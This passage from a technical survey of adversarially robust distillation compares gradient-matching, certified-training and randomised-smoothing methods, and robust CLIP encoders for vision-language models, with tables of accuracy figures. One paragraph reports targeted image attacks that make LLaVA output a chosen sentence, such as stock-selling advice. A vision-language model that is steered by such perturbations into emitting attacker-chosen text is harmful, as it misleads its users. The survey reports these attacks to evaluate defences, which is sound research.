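In an ImageNet experiment, the teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and the student was a ResNet-18. At a radius of 0.003, which is less than one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the student's accuracy under PGD was 1.5% with ordinary distillation and 37.5% with gradient matching. Under AutoAttack, the gradient-matched student's accuracy was 31.9% at the same radius and 3.9% at 0.01. Its clean accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 66.3% for ordinary distillation. A pre-trained vision transformer did better as a student. It kept its clean accuracy of about 77.7%,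 and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003 rose from 6.0% to 32.6%.

The teacher did not have to be robust. An ordinary vision transformer with 6.0% accuracy at 0.003 produced a ResNet-18 with 25.0%, while the same student without a teacher had 0.4%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from smaller gradients in general, as with a gradient penalty. Shao and colleagues didn't compare against a target of zero, which would have settled this.

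### Differences in place of derivatives

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, avoid computing gradients for the match. Their method, the indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM), takes the perturbation $\delta$ that the training attack has already found and evaluates both networks at $x+\delta$ and $x-\delta$. To second order, with $Q(\delta)$ for the quadratic terms,

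$$z(x\pm\delta) \approx z(x) \pm J(x)\,\delta + Q(\delta).$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels both $z(x)$ and $Q(\delta)$:

$$z(x+\delta) - z(x-\delta) \approx 2\,J(x)\,\delta$$

For example, suppose the cat margin is $3 - 60u + 500u^2$ after a move of length $u$ in some direction. The margin is 1.65 at $u=0.03$ and 5.25 at $u=-0.03$. The difference is −3.6, which is exactly $2 \times (-60) \times 0.03$. A one-sided difference from the clean image would be −1.35 instead of −1.8 because of the curvature.

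IGDM adds the following term to an existing distillation loss, with a weight $\alpha$ that grows during training:

$$\alpha\, D\big(z_S(x+\delta)-z_S(x-\delta),\; z_T(x+\delta)-z_T(x-\delta)\big)$$

This loss can be minimised with ordinary backpropagation. For each image, it constrains the gradients only along $\delta$, but as the student changes, the attack finds new directions in which the output changes a lot.

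To support the linear approximation, Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to images and measured the part of the output that the approximation missed. It was 1.2% to 1.6% of the whole output for three robust teachers. This is limited support, because random noise barely changes a robust network's output, so an error that is small relative to the whole output could still be large relative to the change. The results below are better evidence that the approximation is good enough.

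Matching outputs at perturbed points should already align gradients to some extent. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) derives an equivalence between the two. For random noise $\xi$ with variance $\sigma^2$ per pixel, the first-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|z_S(x+\xi)-z_T(x+\xi)\big\|^2 \approx \big\|z_S(x)-z_T(x)\big\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\big\|J_S(x)-J_T(x)\big\|_F^2,$$

where the last norm sums the squares of all the matrix entries. But $\sigma^2$ is tiny for small noise (0.0001 for a standard deviation of 0.01), so the gradients have little influence on the loss. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) adds that most random directions are uninformative in high dimensions, and uses the teacher's own gradients to choose better ones. IGDM does something similar with the attack, and its separate weight lets the gradients count for more.

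### What IGDM adds to existing losses

Lee and colleagues added the term to five distillation losses. The table shows the students' percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, without and with IGDM. The students are ResNet-18 networks, or a close variant for Tiny ImageNet. The header gives the teachers' accuracies.

| Loss | CIFAR-100 (teacher 38.83) | CIFAR-100 (teacher 30.57) | CIFAR-10 (teacher 56.94) | Tiny ImageNet (teacher 21.78) |
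|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 24.77 → 28.79 | 25.74 → 27.84 | 49.49 → 50.20 | 19.48 → 20.57 |
| Introspective distillation | 25.15 → 27.76 | 26.29 → 27.49 | 50.09 → 51.09 | 19.10 → 20.69 |
| AKD | 25.09 → 28.86 | 25.37 → 28.44 | 48.04 → 50.87 | 19.69 → 20.99 |
| RSLAD | 26.76 → 29.78 | 26.94 → 28.51 | 52.13 → 53.10 | 17.65 → 18.35 |
| AdaAD | 28.06 → 30.32 | 27.81 → 28.87 | 52.79 → 54.02 | 20.60 → 21.17 |

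IGDM improves robust accuracy in all twenty comparisons, and clean accuracy never falls by more than 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100 with the stronger teacher, the gain is two to four points. On CIFAR-10 it is mostly about one point, which is no more than the difference between two laboratories' results for AdaAD with the same teacher and student (52.47% from Lee and colleagues, 51.37% from Huang and colleagues). PGD again overstates some of the gains. With another CIFAR-10 teacher, IGDM improved ARD by 5.0 points under PGD but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack.

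The choice of $\alpha$ may also slightly overstate the method's benefit. Lee and colleagues tuned it separately for each combination of loss, teacher and student, and in both sweeps they published, the value they report has the highest AutoAttack accuracy. The effect can't be large, though, because with ARD on CIFAR-100, every $\alpha$ from 20 to 300 gave between 27.85% and 28.79%, compared with 24.77% without the term.

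Their ablations use this same ARD student. Matching the gradients directly, with second derivatives, reached at most 25.33% across weights from 1 to 10,000. Small weights hardly changed the gradients, and large ones disrupted training so much that clean accuracy fell as low as 43.22%. Lee and colleagues think a raw input gradient is too much like a raw image, so matching it is like matching pixels. Shao and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains from direct matching, but they started from much weaker students.

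Another ablation replaced the teacher's difference with zero, so that the student learned to be flat instead of copying the teacher's slope. The best accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.98%, at a loss weight that reduced clean accuracy from 61.51% to 52.21%. Adding the TRADES penalty gave a similar result. Using the teacher's difference as the target worked much better on both measures, with 28.79% robust and 61.62% clean accuracy.

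IGDM can also save computation. On CIFAR-100 with the stronger teacher, AdaAD reached 28.06% robust accuracy with its usual attack through the teacher, and training took 10.6 minutes per epoch. Attacking only the student lowered accuracy to 25.62%. Adding IGDM to AdaAD with the student-only attack raised it to 29.34%, at 3.4 minutes per epoch.

IGDM brought the student's input gradients closer to the teacher's. Adding it to ARD raised the average cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction) from 0.439 to 0.571. Lee and colleagues report that students with better-aligned gradients tend to be more robust, but alignment doesn't fully explain robustness. With the weaker CIFAR-100 teacher, plain AdaAD had a similarity of 0.736 and an accuracy of 27.81% under AutoAttack, while RSLAD with IGDM had a lower similarity, 0.709, but a higher accuracy, 28.51%.

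### Whether training makes networks smoother

The most direct measurements of smoothness come from networks trained without a teacher. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched around each test image for the point $x'$ with the largest ratio of output change to input change,

$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_\infty},$$

and averaged these ratios over the test set. The search takes only ten gradient steps, so the estimates may be too low. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.031, with accuracy under ten steps of PGD:

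| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Average local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
| Penalty on departures from linearity | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.68 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 22.42 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 |

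Adversarial training made the network about 16 times smoother than ordinary training did, and TRADES with $\beta=6$ made it about 33 times smoother. But smoothness alone predicts robustness poorly. The network trained with the gradient penalty was as smooth as the one trained with TRADES at $\beta=1$ but had half its robust accuracy. The network trained with the linearity penalty was as robust as the one trained with the gradient penalty, though more than three times as steep. The guaranteed radius depends on $m/L$, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and Yang and colleagues did not report the margins. The gradient penalty probably reduced the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant.

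The evidence for distilled students is less direct. Shao and colleagues measured a linearity gap of 21.69 with ordinary training, 10.29 with clean-image distillation and 3.03 with ARD, so the distilled students' losses were much less curved. Some of this difference could come from smaller logits, which also reduce the gap. Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the student's gradient and the teacher's. This limits the student's steepness at the test images, because its gradient can be longer than the teacher's by at most that distance. It is reasonable to believe that these students are smoother than ordinary networks, but neither group measured Lipschitz constants and margins together, and nobody has shown how much of the students' robustness this smoothness explains.

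### When smoothness costs accuracy

In the CIFAR-10 table, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 halves the Lipschitz estimate, adds 4.9 points of robust accuracy, and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. On MNIST, with a small network, Yang and colleagues found that too large a $\beta$ lowers both accuracies. Raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 reduced the estimate from 7.83 to 2.87, but clean accuracy fell from 98.96% to 97.54% and robust accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%. The network also fit its training images less well.

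They argue that this trade-off is not inherent in the data. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, almost seven times the attack radius. If whole classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can score each class by its distance from the image, divided by $r$, and predict the class with the lowest score. By the triangle inequality, each score changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance, so a perturbation smaller than $r$ changes it by less than 1. The correct class starts with a score of 0 and every other class with at least 2, so the prediction cannot change.

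This proves that a smooth, accurate and robust classifier exists, but building it requires knowing every image that belongs to each class. A trained network has to generalise from a sample, and robust networks do this badly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Adding dropout to TRADES training at $\beta=6$ raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and lowered the Lipschitz estimate from 13.05 to 8.13, with no loss of clean accuracy. With plain adversarial training, the same dropout slightly raised the CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz estimate and did not make it more robust.

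Huang and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy to the fixed targets of ARD and RSLAD, which they think make the student too smooth. They take the argument from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), which argues that the correct class probabilities change slightly from one image to the next, so a loss that penalizes any change in outputs has the wrong optimum.

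The zero-target ablation of Lee and colleagues supports the complaint, since extra flatness greatly reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness. Their results with a smaller student do not support it. On CIFAR-100 with the stronger teacher, a MobileNetV2 trained with RSLAD's fixed targets had 61.29% clean accuracy and 26.18% under AutoAttack, while AdaAD gave 61.89% and 23.80%. RSLAD trained for 300 epochs and AdaAD for 200, which may explain some of the gap. A small network may also be unable to match how the teacher's output changes from one input point to another, in which case a constant target is easier to learn.

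## Distillation with provable robustness bounds

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower it. A certificate is a proof, for one network and one image, that no perturbation within the radius changes the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier finds such a proof. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

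Gradient masking cannot inflate certified accuracy, because the proof covers every point within the radius, not only those an attack reached. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't inflate it either, because the bounds on them are also multiplied by 100, so a proof that failed before still fails.

### Propagating bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and computes the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, gives the example $y = 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. Subtracting that output from 2 also gives a range of 0 to 2, which proves that $y$ is never negative.

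Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a range for each of a classifier's logits. Suppose the cat logit lies between 4.5 and 7.5, the dog logit between 1.5 and 4.4, and the truck logit lower still. The cat logit then leads by at least 0.1 for every permitted perturbation, so the image is certified. If the dog logit's upper bound were 5, the worst-case lead would be −0.5 and IBP could not certify the image.

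That failure would not mean an adversarial example exists, because IBP ignores how the values of different units depend on each other. If two units compute the same $x$ between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives a range of −2 to 2. Complete verifiers remove such errors by splitting the problem into cases, one where a particular ReLU is active and one where it isn't, and bounding each case separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so researchers set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time.

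Verifiers rarely succeed on adversarially trained networks. Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten images for any such network, including an MNIST network with 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. Certified training therefore makes the bounds part of the loss. If $\Delta_j$ is the worst-case lead of the right class over class $j$ according to IBP, the loss is

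$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{-\Delta_j}\Big).$$

The IBP loss is never smaller than the cross-entropy under the best possible attack, but training on it alone lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the IBP network of Mao and colleagues had 67.49% clean and 55.99% certified accuracy, compared with 88.67% clean accuracy for PGD training. Newer methods combine the IBP loss with the cross-entropy on attacked images. For example, MTL-IBP minimises $(1-\alpha)\,H(y,p(x')) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}$, where $x'$ is the attacked image, and reaches 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy.

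### Randomised smoothing

Label smoothing and distillation change the training targets but still deploy an ordinary network. Randomised smoothing changes the deployed classifier itself. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy with a base network, and returns the class with the most votes. If the top class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

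$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the winner. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and vote shares of 95% and 5%, the radius is 0.41.

This is another case of the $m/L$ bound. For each class, $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. The gap between two classes' values therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$, and dividing the gap by this constant gives $R$. The averaging guarantees this smoothness for any base network, so even one with an adversarial example next to every image can produce a robust vote.

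The guarantee is probabilistic, because one can only estimate the vote shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Bound propagation, which the work below uses for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, gives certainty but scales poorly to large networks. Randomised smoothing scales better. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. Results in the two norms are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over an image changes each pixel value by only about 2.3/255.

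### Adding a teacher to certified training

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use an adversarially trained teacher to improve certified training. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

AD-CERT trains the student to match its output on an image attacked with PGD, $p(x')$, to the teacher's output on the clean image, $q(x)$. This is the distillation term of Adversarially Robust Distillation at a temperature of 1. The IBP term uses the true label instead of the teacher's output. AD-CERT is therefore MTL-IBP with $q(x)$ replacing the label in the loss on attacked images. The teacher and student are both seven-layer convolutional networks, and the teacher is frozen.

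In the earlier example of an attacked cat picture that the student mistakes for a dog, the distillation term is 0.184. If IBP gives cat a worst-case lead of −1 over dog and 1 over truck, the IBP term is $\ln(1+e+e^{-1})$, or 1.41. Melis and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$ on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which makes the IBP term most of the loss. They use $\alpha=0.01$ at 2/255, where the IBP term contributes only 0.014, though loose bounds can make it much larger.

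Melis and colleagues point out that the loss on a soft target is lowest at a finite margin, whereas the loss on a hard label keeps falling as the margin grows. They suggest that soft targets therefore make the objective smoother. But label smoothing also sets a finite margin, and their ablations don't include it, so the benefit might not require a teacher.

To certify the students, they first ran AutoAttack on each correctly classified image, then tried increasingly precise verifiers for up to 1,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certification took three days, compared with about seven hours for training. The table compares AD-CERT with the MTL-IBP results of Mao and colleagues, in per cent:

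| Dataset and radius | Clean, no teacher | Clean, teacher | Certified, no teacher | Certified, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18 | 99.25 | 98.37 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74 | 98.85 | 93.90 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 | 79.21 | 64.41 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 | 53.69 | 35.41 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 | 40.06 | 27.73 | 28.19 |

Certified accuracy is higher with a teacher in all five settings, but by at most 0.7 points. On MNIST, another method without a teacher comes within 0.03 points of AD-CERT at both radii.

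### How much of the gain comes from the teacher

Gains this small could have other causes. Mao and colleagues used a different verifier, and Melis and colleagues adjusted several settings for Tiny ImageNet. Melis and colleagues also tried four teachers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and kept the one whose student had the highest certified accuracy. The four students ranged from 35.21% to 35.84%, a range that includes MTL-IBP's 35.41%. Over three training runs in this setting, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%, but MTL-IBP's results varied by ±0.90, more than the difference between the two averages.

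The teacher's robustness matters surprisingly little in this test. Replacing the robust teacher with an ordinary one lowered certified accuracy from 35.84% to 35.37%. Using the attacked image as the teacher's input gave slightly lower accuracy, 35.03%. Presumably most of the student's robustness comes from the IBP term, which has half the weight here.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a better-controlled comparison, training each network six times with and without a teacher. His method, CC-Dist, matches the activations before the final layer instead of the outputs, and includes IBP bounds in the matching term. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. On Tiny ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 26.45% to 27.61% and clean accuracy from 41.31%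 to 43.86%. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either dataset, so a robust teacher seems to help at small radii. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a point, but certified accuracy changed only from 34.89% to 35.05%, which is well within the noise.

Melis and colleagues claim that matching outputs can beat matching internal features by up to 5.4 points of certified accuracy. That figure comes from CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where they measured 65.20% for AD-CERT, which matches outputs, and 59.80% for CC-Dist, which matches features. But they ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and with a different teacher from De Palma's. AD-CERT's result is less than a point above De Palma's own average of 64.43% for CC-Dist.

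### Certified Robustness Transfer

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, apply distillation to randomised smoothing, mainly to save time. Their teacher is a base network that already gives a certifiably robust vote. The student sees the same noisy images as the teacher and learns to match its probabilities, with no labels and no attack. The loss is the average of

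$$\big\|q(x+\eta) - p(x+\eta)\big\|_2, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT) should be less fragile than distillation on clean images, because its certificate depends only on the base network's predictions for noisy images, and the student trains on the same kind of images.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the teacher was a 110-layer residual network trained with SmoothMix, a slower method that uses adversarial perturbations as well as noise. The table gives certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, with $\sigma=0.25$, and training time in hours. The first method trains on noisy images with the true labels.

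| Network | Noise and labels | SmoothMix | CRT | Hours, noise and labels | Hours, SmoothMix | Hours, CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 48.67% | 53.78% | 58.31% | 4.55 | 45.21 | 4.80 |
| DLA | 54.48% | 57.69% | 58.26% | 3.08 | 35.60 | 3.46 |
| RegNetX | 50.32% | 56.36% | 59.36% | 3.05 | 15.39 | 3.44 |

Replacing the true labels with the teacher's outputs raises certified accuracy by 4 to 10 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 4, with almost the same training time. CRT also beats SmoothMix on all three networks, partly because of a different training schedule. When Vaishnavi and colleagues gave SmoothMix the same schedule, CRT led by 3.3 and 2.1 points on two networks and trailed slightly on DLA. They trained each network only once, so the safest conclusion is that CRT keeps roughly all of the certified accuracy.

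The three students took 11.7 hours to train, 88% less than the 96.2 hours for SmoothMix. Including the teacher's 19 hours, the total was 30.7 hours, about a third of the SmoothMix time. If there is no existing teacher, one can first train a small network and distil it into a large one. A 20-layer teacher and a 110-layer student took 10.1 hours in total, compared with 19.0 for training the large network directly, and the average certified radius fell only from 0.550 to 0.540.

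On ImageNet, this shortcut reduces robustness much more. An 18-layer SmoothMix teacher had an average certified radius of 0.653, and its 50-layer student reached 0.661, but a 50-layer network trained directly reached 0.799. The student's robustness depends mostly on the teacher's, so a larger student benefits little from its extra capacity when the teacher is weak.

CRT also failed with a teacher certified by bound propagation, so that kind of certificate doesn't make a network a good teacher for randomized smoothing. As the base of a smoothed classifier, the teacher had an average radius of only 0.064, and its student had 0.065. Vaishnavi and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's stricter training, which requires it to be correct at every point within the radius. Another likely reason is that the teacher had never trained on heavy noise.

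### The gap between proof and attack

Vaishnavi and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, but Melis and colleagues measured both for AD-CERT. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset and radius | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
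| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The students' robustness is real, since their certified accuracy is at most 3.3 points below their accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the difference is only 0.85 points, and no attack within that radius can reduce the student's accuracy below 35.84%.

The teachers have almost no such guarantee. Melis and colleagues found that the teachers' certified accuracy was about zero, but they tested only ten images per teacher. De Palma tested similar teachers on 500 images and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. If the true rate were 17.4%, a sample of ten would contain no certified image about 15% of the time, so the two results are compatible. Low certified accuracy means only that verifiers couldn't prove more of the images robust in the time allowed,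 not that the teachers are fragile. The same probably applies to students trained only with adversarial distillation.

Making a student certifiable at the usual CIFAR-10 radius lowers its accuracy, especially on clean images. Melis and colleagues trained one student with the distillation term alone and another with the IBP term added, using the same teacher. The IBP term lowered clean accuracy from 77.08% to 53.49% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.64% to 36.46%, but gave the student 35.60% certified accuracy. Larger distilled students without certificates score around 50% under AutoAttack at this radius.

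Distillation doesn't give the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 either. SortNet, a network whose architecture limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, reaches 40.39% without a teacher, 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, and its clean accuracy is about a point higher. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may be fundamentally limited at this radius, and proposes distilling into Lipschitz-limited networks as future work.

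## Frozen originals as references for vision-language and language models

The students so far have been classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo write captions and answer questions about images, so no list of labels covers every correct output. Both process images with CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors called embeddings and place an image close to its matching caption. An attacker who can shift the image embedding controls what the language model receives. The original CLIP encoder can serve as the reference network for training a more robust replacement.

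### FARE

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, copy CLIP's image encoder and fine-tune the copy, $\phi$, while keeping the original, $\phi_0$, frozen. Their method, Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), minimises

$$\sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2.$$

For each image $x_i$, PGD searches for the perturbed image $z$ whose embedding under the FARE student is farthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. A training step then updates the student to reduce that distance. Cui and colleagues also used a frozen natural network as the reference, but their student was a classifier and matched logits instead of embeddings. The FARE student also starts as an exact copy of its reference. This copy is a bad solution to the training objective because the original's embeddings move a long way under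 attack.

FARE can train on any collection of images, without labels, because both the attack and the training step use only the distance to the original embedding. The loss also limits how far clean embeddings move, without a separate term, because $x_i$ itself lies within the radius and the maximum is at least the distance at that point. If the loss is small, the clean embeddings have hardly moved, and a language model that learned to use the original encoder can use the new one without retraining. Fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

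### TeCoA, the supervised alternative

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training, 2023) fine-tunes the same encoder with labels. CLIP can classify images into classes it never trained on (zero-shot classification) by embedding a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and picking the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to the image. TeCoA uses these similarities as logits for ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), TeCoA was meant to preserve the link between images and text, which standard adversarial training breaks.

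Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA constrains the embeddings only in relation to the ImageNet class phrases, so they can shift arbitrarily in relation to other texts. They also point out that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. If fine-tuning changes an embedding from (3, 4) to (30, 40), its cosine similarities stay the same, but the language model receives a vector ten times as long. FARE would penalize this change by the squared distance, $27^2+36^2$, or 2,025.

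Measurements on 500 ImageNet images support this. For encoders trained at a radius of 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding on clean images was 292.7 with TeCoA and 47.6 with FARE. Under attack at the same radius, it was 335.0 with TeCoA, 81.9 with FARE and 903.8 with the original encoder.

These numbers also give a rough bound on smoothness. By the triangle inequality, an attack within the radius can move the FARE encoder's embedding by at most $\sqrt{81.9}+\sqrt{47.6}$, or about 16, which is about half the $\sqrt{903.8}$, or 30, for the original encoder. (These are root-mean-square distances, and they assume that the attack found the maximum.) *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) also finds that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP encoders much less sensitive to random noise, but counts this as a pitfall of the method because the encoder responds less to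 subtle differences between images.

### Results without retraining

Schlarmann and colleagues put the new encoders into LLaVA and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions on the COCO dataset and percentage accuracy on the question-answering dataset VQAv2. CIDEr measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The number after each method is its training radius.

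| Image encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

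FARE keeps much more of the clean performance than TeCoA. It is also more robust on captioning, but the two are about equally robust on question answering. An attack at 4/255 still cuts the most robust model's score by more than half on both tasks.

Zero-shot classification shows a similar pattern. Over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, the original encoder averaged 73.1% clean accuracy, FARE trained at 4/255 averaged 61.1%, and TeCoA averaged 54.2%. Under the first two attacks of AutoAttack at 4/255, average accuracy was 32.4% for FARE and 31.9% for TeCoA. TeCoA, which had trained with ImageNet labels, led by 11 points under attack on ImageNet. The frozen reference therefore seems to help mainly by preserving what CLIP already does well, and most of the robustness comes from training on attacked images.

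The two methods were equally good at stopping an attacker who wants LLaVA to output a particular sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. At radius 4/255, this attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with either encoder trained at that radius. The attack needed 10,000 steps to be reliable. With 500 steps at 2/255, it succeeded in 59.3% of attempts with the original encoder, which would have made the undefended model look partly robust.

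### Stronger attacks and larger radii

FARE's scores depend heavily on the attack. Under an earlier attack at 2/255, OpenFlamingo with FARE scored 67.9 on COCO, not far below its clean score of 74.1. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced that attack with a sequence of attacks that target several correct captions in turn, and the score fell to 30.4. At 4/255, the same change lowered the score from 55.6 to 21.7. The numbers in the table come from their main results, which use the stronger sequence.

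The training radius also matters. With a smaller CLIP encoder trained at 1/255, FARE and TeCoA had almost the same zero-shot accuracy under attack at that radius, 38.0% and 38.2%. Under attack at 4/255, FARE had 2.9% and TeCoA had 9.6%.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, retrained FARE at the higher image resolution that LLaVA uses and tested it at 8/255, twice its training radius. They also tested Sim-CLIP, a successor that replaces FARE's squared distance with cosine similarity, according to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). Their own preferred encoder is the same size but was trained on attacked images and their captions at web scale, with no requirement to stay close to the original CLIP. The table shows average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy, in per cent,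 on four question-answering datasets. "Single" is one 100-step attack, and "sequence" is a stronger series of attacks similar to that of Schlarmann and colleagues.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, single | Captions, sequence | Questions, clean | Questions, single | Questions, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
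| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

The stronger attack removes two thirds of FARE's remaining caption score. Attacks designed to produce a particular caption also succeed against FARE most of the time at this radius. Malik and colleagues conclude that having to match the original CLIP embeddings strictly limits robustness.

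That conclusion is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The web-scale encoder saw far more data during adversarial training, and they trained LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with it. FARE was trained for two passes through ImageNet and inserted into an existing model. A fairer test would give FARE the same data and radius. Their result shows that replacing the encoder alone takes little training but gives limited protection.

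Simply raising FARE's training radius has a cost. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy drops substantially at radii of 8/255 and 10/255 and that training becomes unstable early on. The fixed target is a likely reason, as in the distillation methods that lost accuracy at large radii. Their method keeps the FARE loss but adds a limit on how far the clean embedding may drift:

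$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

A small extra network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image. Khodabandeh and colleagues report that this gives a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than a clean-image penalty with a fixed weight. They also prove that the limit keeps every cosine similarity within $2\sqrt\rho$ of its original value. At $\rho=0.1$, one of their settings, this allows a change of 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the theorem guarantees little and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

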